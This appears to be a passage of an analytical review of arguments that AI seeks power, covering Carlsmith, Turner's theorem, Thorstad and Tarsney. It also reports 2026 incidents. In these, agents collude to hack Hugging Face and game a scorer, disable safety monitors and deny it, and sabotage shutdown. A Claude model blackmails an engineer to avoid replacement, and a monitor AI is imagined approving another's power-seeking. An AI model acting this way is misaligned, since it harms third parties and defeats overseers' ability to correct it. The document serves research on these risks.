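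Finally, a planner may not seek power because gaining it isn't worth the effort or risk. Carlsmith argues that people who seem unambitious would often take power if it were easy to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The same may be true of an AI. A system that behaves well because its chances of gaining power are poor could start to seek it when its abilities improve or the people overseeing it become careless, even if its objectives stay the same.

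### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a version of instrumental convergence. As a simple example of its argument, suppose an agent can take one action that leads to end state A, or another that lets it choose among end states B, C and D. It stays in its end state forever, collects that state's reward, and always makes the best choice. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, ignoring ties, so the second action is best three times in four. If A stands for being switched off, three-quarters of agents with rewards drawn this way will avoid it, although none of them values staying on for its own sake.

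Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get from position s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current position, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a position that leads only to A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A position with a choice of three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

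The theorem covers much more complicated environments and doesn't assume random rewards. Suppose the rewards are 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, so the agent chooses A. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states, but in 18 of them the highest reward goes to B, C or D. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of futures one action opens up contains a copy of the set another action opens up, then at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They call this a tendency to seek power.

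A real agent has only one reward function, and the three-in-four figure applies to it only if every reshuffling was equally likely. Developers try to make some reshufflings much more likely than others. Suppose they fix the reward for A at 0.9 and the other three rewards still fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of those three exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so most agents now choose A. The result also changes if B, C and D are so similar that they always have the same reward. The agent then chooses between only two different outcomes, and each action is best half the time.

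Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible reward function rewards being shut down and nothing else, the shut-down state has the most power by their measure. Their proof covers agents that always choose optimally, and they leave extending it to trained systems for later work.

Garfinkel illustrates the danger of reasoning from what most possible systems would do with an analogy that Carlsmith repeats in the 2024 essay. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, because its manufacturer selected the arrangement very carefully. The theorem doesn't establish whether developers can select an AI's objectives with enough care, which is a question about training.

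### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who fear power-seeking AI have been running several claims together. In June 2026, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, set out three of them, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
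3. Many would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his widely used definition of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom infers that agents will pursue something from the claim that it would help them. This doesn't follow, because agents usually have more than one goal, as Thorstad points out. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

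The amount of power matters too. Nearly everyone wants to be paid for their work, far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just because they would fail. Carlsmith accepts that some unintended power-seeking is fairly harmless. His example, from Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions.

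A common defense of the catastrophic claim is that people will deploy misaligned AI. Thorstad says this argument requires a severely misaligned AI, such as one that puts far too little weight on human disempowerment or values some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is also misaligned, but it isn't dangerous.

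There are reasons to worry that training will go that wrong. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a more alarming case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to test treatments on them.

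Thorstad replies that the real examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a lot about morality and what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours, because that would cause unnecessary harm.

An AI's well-behaved answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do, because the answer can't show which motive lies behind it. Carlsmith argued that the hard part is getting a system to pursue what people want for its own sake, since any capable system will probably understand what they want. He imagines agents trained to collect bananas, which might understand human wishes perfectly and carry them out as long as they get bananas in return, but still value only bananas. Experiments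 on reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues make this a practical concern, because one model broke its promises far less often when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Thorstad's third claim is also stronger in one respect than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that *some* deployed systems seek power, and his fifth concerns their combined effect. Both could be true even if only one widely used system in a hundred sought power. A takeover could also begin with modest aims. According to the 2024 essay, AI systems might at first want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, as many ambitious people do. Even so, Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why any system would go far enough to cause one.

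### Thorstad's case against the theorem

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem about keeping options open is that it mostly concerns shutdown. If an AI is already trying to disempower people, its resistance to being switched off helps explain why they can't stop it, but not why it is trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will also gather resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture. An agent might keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

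In another objection, developers replace the single shut-down state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that entering is best under most reward functions. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see that all of Dreamland is much the same, and Thorstad agrees, but says this reply gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

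The Dreamland example weakens the theorem more than it weakens Carlsmith's claim. A grid system that aims to supply town A has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however many sheep it could count there, because it can't supply anyone from there. That reason comes from the system's actual objective and doesn't depend on counting states.

The last objection is about reshuffled values. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on these two outcomes, he would prefer robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more reshufflings that favour crime. The number of such reshufflings doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because he didn't get his values at random. He thinks the same would be true of a superintelligent AI with a good, if imperfect, capacity to learn morality and reasonably good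 training. This shows that we can't infer a probability directly from the theorem. But the objection depends on training working about as well as a decent upbringing, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

### What decision theory can predict

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had earlier made a similar distinction. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, he separated the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. He also asked what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his finding as biases towards certain choices, with no guarantee that an agent will make them.

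One of these biases favours choices that leave more options for later. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that this bias may not support the theorem, because disempowering people might also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a troubling way without assuming more about its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of results, certain or probabilistic, that it can bring about. If one choice would let an agent bring about everything another would, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly take it. Survival is a simple example,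 because a surviving agent could do nothing, with the same result as if it no longer existed, and usually has better options as well.

Gallow has complained that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful, which makes the conclusion true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents will sometimes make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict how random agents will choose in all such cases. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can choose a veto or a boost. The veto removes one outcome and leaves an equal chance of the other two. The boost makes one outcome 60% likely and leaves 20% for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the veto, because its expected value is 1 and the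 boost's is 0.8. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 prefers the boost, because its expected value is 0.6 and the veto's is 0.5. So which option gives more power, in the sense that would predict behaviour, depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger if the agent could gain almost absolute power, because it could then bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless the attempt has very large downsides or they can already expect a very good outcome. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world with many strong competitors, where no agent can hope for such power. He also notes that exact probabilities hardly matter for some decisions, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more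 than enough reason to worry.

He leaves open whether an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power, in which case it could turn down power that would help it. He also leaves open whether agents would have to compete for power, since gaining it doesn't always take it from someone else. For example, if a group of friends would all accept any pizza topping one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the topping. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another are more likely to have to compete.

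### Carlsmith's conditions from 2025

By February 2025, Carlsmith had come to think that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in his earlier work. In an essay that month, Carlsmith replaced the general claim with conditions that an AI must meet before it "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic and unintended ways. He sorts them into three groups:

- **Agency.** The AI can plan, and planning drives its behaviour in this case. It sticks to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers at least one plan that involves going rogue.
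- **Motivation.** The AI cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Given everything the AI cares about and everything it could do, going rogue is its best option.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that come close to meeting the agency and motivation conditions, because a good automated employee would meet most of them. He is less sure about incentives, which depend on how satisfied the AI is with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and how much it dislikes failing.

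His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and steal, which she dislikes, and if she succeeded, she would have to flee abroad under a false name. Knowing that $10 million would be useful to her isn't enough to predict what she will do.

The choice can be put into numbers. Let S be the value to the AI of an attempt that succeeds, F the value of one that fails, N the value of good behaviour, and p the chance of success. The attempt pays if

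pS + (1 − p)F > N, which means p > (N − F)/(S − F).

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and good behaviour at 0.8. An attempt is its better option only if the chance of success is above 80%, so with a 50% chance it would do better to behave well.

| Situation | Success | Failure | Good behaviour | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Above 80% |
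| Failure is much worse | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | Above 90% |
| The AI dislikes what it would have to do | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | Above 89% |
| It dislikes this very strongly | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | No chance is high enough |
| Good behaviour gets it little | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Above 10% |

Developers can therefore make an attempt to gain power less attractive by shaping what the AI values, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or what it can do, which he calls option control. Societies combine the two to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors. He thinks AI safety researchers have paid too much attention to the extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with unlimited power.

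The calculation also shows that the older arguments for AI takeover assumed an attempt would carry almost no risk. Bostrom imagined an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists. If a takeover attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, it would leave the AI at most 99% sure, so the AI would do better not to try. Turner and colleagues recall a similar story from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, about an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

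If an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, failure would be so unlikely that the AI could ignore it. A dislike of lying or killing may not deter it much either, since it could probably find a way that avoids whatever it counts as lying or killing. Almost any preference for the result of a takeover would then be enough to motivate one. Carlsmith thinks a single AI might gain this kind of advantage if capabilities grew very fast, but that people may well be able to prevent it. He finds it harder to see how they will avoid a situation where many AI systems could together take control if they chose to.

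Readers of the 2024 essay disagreed about how much an AI would gain from behaving well. One expected its values to overlap so little with people's that good behaviour would be worth almost nothing to it, the last case in the table. Another thought that an AI could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of paperclips without breaking any law, while starting a war would be risky and expensive, and other AIs would have reasons to resist. On this view, even an easy takeover may not be worth the trouble. A third warned that lawful methods could also end in disaster, for example if AI systems got politicians to legalise factories that then boiled the oceans.

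Training might also reward an AI for gaining power so often that it comes to value power for its own sake, a case these conditions don't cover. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but says it needs a different argument, based on how training shapes motives. Evidence against instrumental convergence would therefore not show that AI won't seek power.

### What stays dangerous

A planner that never seeks power may still have a lot of it because people gave it that power. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to a heat-seeking missile that chases the wrong target, rather than to a nuclear plant that melts down, because the system can be very good at what it does. If people had already put Russell's cancer-curing system in charge of the world's vaccines, it would need no further power to give everyone tumours. It might accept a shutdown order immediately, but the order would come too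 late for the people it had already injected.

Slower harm gives people time to remove the system, if they are still able and willing to. But the system might obey someone who wants to seize power.

A strategically aware planner that doesn't seek power for itself might still help another AI to seek it. Carlsmith describes an AI assigned to watch a second AI for signs of power-seeking, which recognises the signs but approves the behaviour anyway. The monitor might gain nothing for itself, but it could have similar goals to the other AI and prefer that AI to succeed.

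Developers may also ask a planner to design or train new systems. Carlsmith's definitions treat each system separately, so a fully PS-aligned AI with good objectives can still make a mistake and build a successor that seeks power. The 2024 essay points out that an AI with a strict rule against killing might have no rule against designing another system that kills. A rule against seeking power could have the same gap, so developers would have to test each new system separately, however well its predecessor had behaved.

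## Whether present AI agents seek power

The leading AI agents of late 2026 probably meet Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. Whether they tend to seek power is much less clear. Some have broken into other organisations' computers, but they seem to have done so mostly to finish a task or get a good score.

### The three properties

Advanced capability is the easiest of the three to establish. Carlsmith's examples of it include scientific research and hacking. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, the same model found a technique that makes training a small language model significantly faster. The newest models' success on AISI's hardest test network suggests that AI also has advanced capability in hacking.

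These abilities are uneven. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes an investigation in which AI agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed a large set of records. The investigators found the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. But the definition requires excellence at only some tasks.

The best evidence of agentic planning comes from another group of OpenAI agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, describes their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent divided a problem into several lines of research and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Another designed an experiment to learn how the test was scored, estimated that the experiment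 was more likely to spoil its result than to improve it, and dropped the idea minutes before submitting its work. That agent would pass even Garfinkel's stricter test for planning, because it improved its decision by thinking rather than by trial and error.

Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Any leading chatbot can explain what it could do with more computing power, but the definition also requires a system to use such knowledge when it plans. Some of the July agents did so when they reasoned that more general capabilities would help the whole group. One reasoned that control of Hugging Face's servers might let it change the test itself. Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* describes an earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which the model o3 read that the company would not deploy a model that performed too well. It reasoned that a high score would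 get it withheld and that it was probably taking an alignment test.

The July agents also made large mistakes about their situation. They spent days trying to get past a check on their methods that OpenAI wasn't using. These mistakes show that the agents' understanding was patchy, but they don't rule out strategic awareness, since people also make plans based on false beliefs.

The best present agents therefore seem to be APS systems, at least on long technical tasks. This judgement is least certain for strategic awareness, because the evidence comes mainly from the models' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what drives their behaviour. Carlsmith's criteria are also easy to meet, so these agents may still be too weak to pose much of a threat.

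### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to post messages that other agents could read, and asked for help.

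By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used login details that one agent had found online, ran their own code on the company's servers and copied private data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about this at the time. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR could not determine.

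OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

METR found that the agents wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked in order to trick it, whereas early reports had suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts,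 and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI model identified these motives from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

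It is hard to say whether this was power-seeking. It was by Carlsmith's standard, because the agents took control of computers against their designers' intentions to pass a test, much as his grid AI might hack into computers to improve its calculations. Seeking access only as a means to pass the test still counts, because instrumental convergence concerns power sought as a means to other goals.

But much of the agents' behaviour was like that of a student who breaks into an examiner's office to read the marking scheme. Most people would call this cheating rather than a bid for power, because the student has no use for the office afterwards. The agent that organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between its servers and the test. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the group, which one would not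 expect of agents that value their own survival.

The agents also shared credentials and hacking tools that often had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and some did so to make the group more capable in general. This looks more like seeking power, as it would if the student had also copied the office keys for her friends. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents will take power as a means to an end, but weak evidence that they want to keep it.

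Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She points to the number of agents, their cooperation and their attempts to falsify records of their actions. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents could be motivated to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She adds that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people because they were focused on the automated scorer.

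A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful for doing so. This may well be correct, but it isn't much of an alternative, because instrumental convergence predicts that ordinary goals will make such behavior useful.

A better reason for doubt is that the test was unusual. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader attributed the behaviour to ExploitGym's impossible tasks, which the reader estimated at 30 to 40% of the total. An agent told to hack, with no legitimate way to succeed, has a strong reason to look for another way. Such behaviour might be much rarer in ordinary work.

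### Other incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 481 million of its transcripts and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but this was false because someone had misconfigured the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

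Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that in July Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Anthropic later changed its assessment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming poor security together with two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. SecurityWeek reports that 15 outside parties installed the package and that the model used it to get into a security company's systems. A false instruction can explain why a model starts to attack a real target, but it is a weaker excuse if the model then explains away signs that the target is real.

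On 9 October Anthropic reported another group of cases, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says the company described most of them as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool, it exploited a flaw in the university's server to complete its calculations. Mythos 5 reached public data that normally costs money. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic thought the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

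None of these actions gave Claude lasting control over anything. The university case involved unauthorised access to a computer, as the July attack did, but Claude apparently used that access only to finish the sum.

OpenAI has published similar cases. The model that disproved the Erdős conjecture was told to post some test results only on the workplace chat service Slack. Instead, it spent over an hour getting past restrictions and posted the results publicly on GitHub, following the test's own rules. OpenAI paused the model, retrained it to remember users' instructions better and added monitoring. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees early forms of instrumental convergence in behaviour like this and thinks better monitoring won't be enough as models improve.

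Two cases from October more directly concern human control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol agent whose user had told it not to post in Slack during a search. The agent took this as a reason to suppress safety alerts to the security team. In the other case, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy the design of an existing program. The agent removed a safety monitor to match the original, then denied it when the user asked directly.

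OpenAI suggested that its agents may have disabled their monitoring out of "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Disabling a monitor makes an agent harder to correct, whatever the reason. The false denial is hard to explain as too much obedience, but it could have been a mistake by a model that had lost track of its own changes.

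Published incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby*, a Czech news report from Refresher, notes that OpenAI itself cautions against reading them that way. Controlled tests can measure how often the behaviour occurs, but only under the test's conditions.

### Tests of shutdown and self-preservation

In May 2025 the AI safety firm Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems, warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished, and told them to allow it if that happened. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown program in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. Palisade suspected that training on maths and coding had rewarded the OpenAI models for getting around obstacles.

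Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 models, and Thorstad (2026) reviews their results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

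Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether if the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. The models also stopped resisting altogether if they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The second result is good evidence against self-preservation as the motive, since a model that cared about its survival should have resisted more. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

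In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models comply with shutdown requests on a wider range of tasks. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop and observed how a model responded. The model could check whether the request came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

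Biyani and colleagues also tried the requests without any way to check them. In a third version, they hid a request in a file or query result that the agent read. The correct response was to ignore it, because an outsider could have planted it there. The table gives results for five of the models on Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the most failures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
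| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, but it also ignored nearly all the planted ones. Gemini did the reverse. A high rate of "resistance" may therefore partly reflect sensible suspicion. But most of the agents that failed to stop in the version without checks just kept working, so their reasons are hard to know.

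Suspicion can't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model put the task first, and in 18.5% it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks like a simple mistake. A model also counted as non-compliant if it just kept working, which is much milder than sabotaging a shutdown program.

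Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test comes closer to showing a model trying to preserve itself. Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails suggesting that a new model would soon replace it. Other emails revealed that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the replacement would share its values. In another scenario, where it appeared to have been copied to an outside computer, the model made backups of itself. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct rates as high as 96% in some of Anthropic's tests and similar behavior by other companies' models.

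The blackmail scenario was deliberately extreme. Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* explains that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic says newer models no longer do this, and now thinks the behaviour originally came from online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, Claude may have been playing a familiar character rather than reasoning that survival would serve its goals. That would weaken the test as evidence for instrumental convergence. It would be less reassuring about safety, since blackmail does the same harm either way.

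### How to tell the explanations apart

There are four main explanations for all this behaviour, and more than one could be true of the same agent.

The first explanation is task persistence. A persistent agent works around anything that blocks its task, such as a broken web page or a safety monitor, and stops when the task is done. This fits most of Anthropic's October cases. A reward-seeking agent behaves similarly, but its goal is a high score rather than a finished task. Researchers could separate the two by telling an agent that its score is already final but that the user still needs the result. A reward-seeker should then stop trying. The July agents' intense focus on the scorer suggests reward-seeking, which experiments have also found in other models. But some of those agents gave up their own chances of a high score in order to help the others, which simple reward-seeking doesn't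 explain unless they believed those chances were already gone.

If confusion about instructions causes the problem, clearer instructions should solve it, as they did in DeepMind's version of the shutdown test. Confusion is a poor explanation for the July attack, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

An agent that seeks power as a means to its goals should gather more access than its current task needs, keep that access afterwards and resist people who try to take it back. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent two equally easy ways to finish a task, one of which also leaves it in control of the computer system. An agent that is merely persistent should have no consistent preference between them. If an agent regularly chose the option that gave it control, especially when it expected more work later, it would show the tendency that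 Carlsmith's argument requires.

For the October cases, OpenAI plans paired tests, repeated runs from the same point and measurements of the models' internal activity. The two tests in a pair might differ only in whether a safety monitor or ordinary software blocks the agent. If agents remove both equally often, they are probably reading their instructions too broadly. If they remove the monitor more often, they may be trying to avoid oversight.

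The July attack will be harder to explain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for investigations into how training produces such motives. METR's own investigation didn't cover that question, and METR couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

Persistence, combined with reward-seeking in the July case, currently explains more of the evidence than a general desire for power does. Persistence can still lead to power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense when power is the best way to finish a task. It also explains some behaviour poorly, as in case studies from 2026, published by Anthropic, in which models acted against a user's instructions from motives of their own, such as protecting another model.

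### Limits of the evidence

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This can make models look either safer or less safe than they are. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This seems to be partly because of what the models thought the test was for.

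The rates also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance could be 72% or 2%, depending on how firmly the instructions prioritized shutdown, so neither figure measures a fixed tendency. Low rates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one experiment don't guarantee low rates in other kinds of work.

The most important gap in these tests is that none offered a model a realistic chance of lasting control over people. An agent may behave well because an attempt to gain power would probably fail. A model that stops fixing a program when its operator tells it to might act differently if it ran much of a company. Such opportunities are growing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

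## How each gap changes the risk argument

Two apparent objections to Carlsmith's three properties have opposite effects on the risk estimate. The first is that a dictator with obedient machines could cause a catastrophe without any APS system, which makes the total risk from AI higher than Carlsmith's figure. The second is that an APS system that never seeks power may cause no catastrophe, which is a reason to lower the figure itself.

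### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient, since most houses contain oxygen and don't burn.

Some routes to an AI catastrophe don't involve APS systems. Even if developers made every APS system behave perfectly, an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war started by a false alarm could still ruin humanity's future. The six premises therefore cover only part of the risk, and the total risk is at least as large as that part.

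Carlsmith calls his estimates "lower bounds" even for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI, because one could happen if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He also notes that "systems that don't qualify as APS might seek power in misaligned ways". He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for all these cases together. He gives no estimate for the cases that another footnote excludes, such as AI that gives power to the wrong people.

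His figure is a lower bound only for someone who accepts his probabilities. A reader who thinks premise 3 is very unlikely could believe in several of the missing routes and still put the total risk below 5%.

Planners that don't seek power show that the three properties are not sufficient for risk, but Carlsmith never claimed they were. When he set the bar for advanced capability, he wrote that he was erring "on the side of 'necessary' rather than 'sufficient' for riskiness", and he doubts that any capability threshold is both. The definition covers systems whose power-seeking would be worth worrying about, and premises 3 to 5 deal with whether they seek power and what follows if they do. Planners that don't seek power are therefore a reason to lower estimates of how often such systems seek it, but not to change the definition.

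Suppose new experiments show that training easily removes unwanted power-seeking. This makes premise 3, that PS-aligned systems are much harder to build, less likely. But the probability for premise 4 already assumes that premise 3 is true, so it applies to worlds where training turned out to be difficult, and the experiments are a poor guide to those worlds. They therefore give little support for halving premises 4 and 5 along with premise 3, which would cut the overall estimate from 5.1% to 0.6%. Evidence that power-seeking systems usually seek only a little power, however, would bear on premise 5.

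The leading agents of 2026 probably meet the definition already. If premises 1 and 2 are true, the other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%, about double the original estimate. Meeting the definition this early is a reason to raise the estimate, because it leaves more than 40 years for stronger systems to arrive before 2070. But the definition sets a low bar, as Carlsmith reminded readers who assign their own probabilities, so an agent that barely meets it does not justify doubling the estimate.

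### The combined figure

Suppose, purely for illustration, that all the routes outside the six premises have a 4% chance between them of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. If they are independent of the power-seeking route, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

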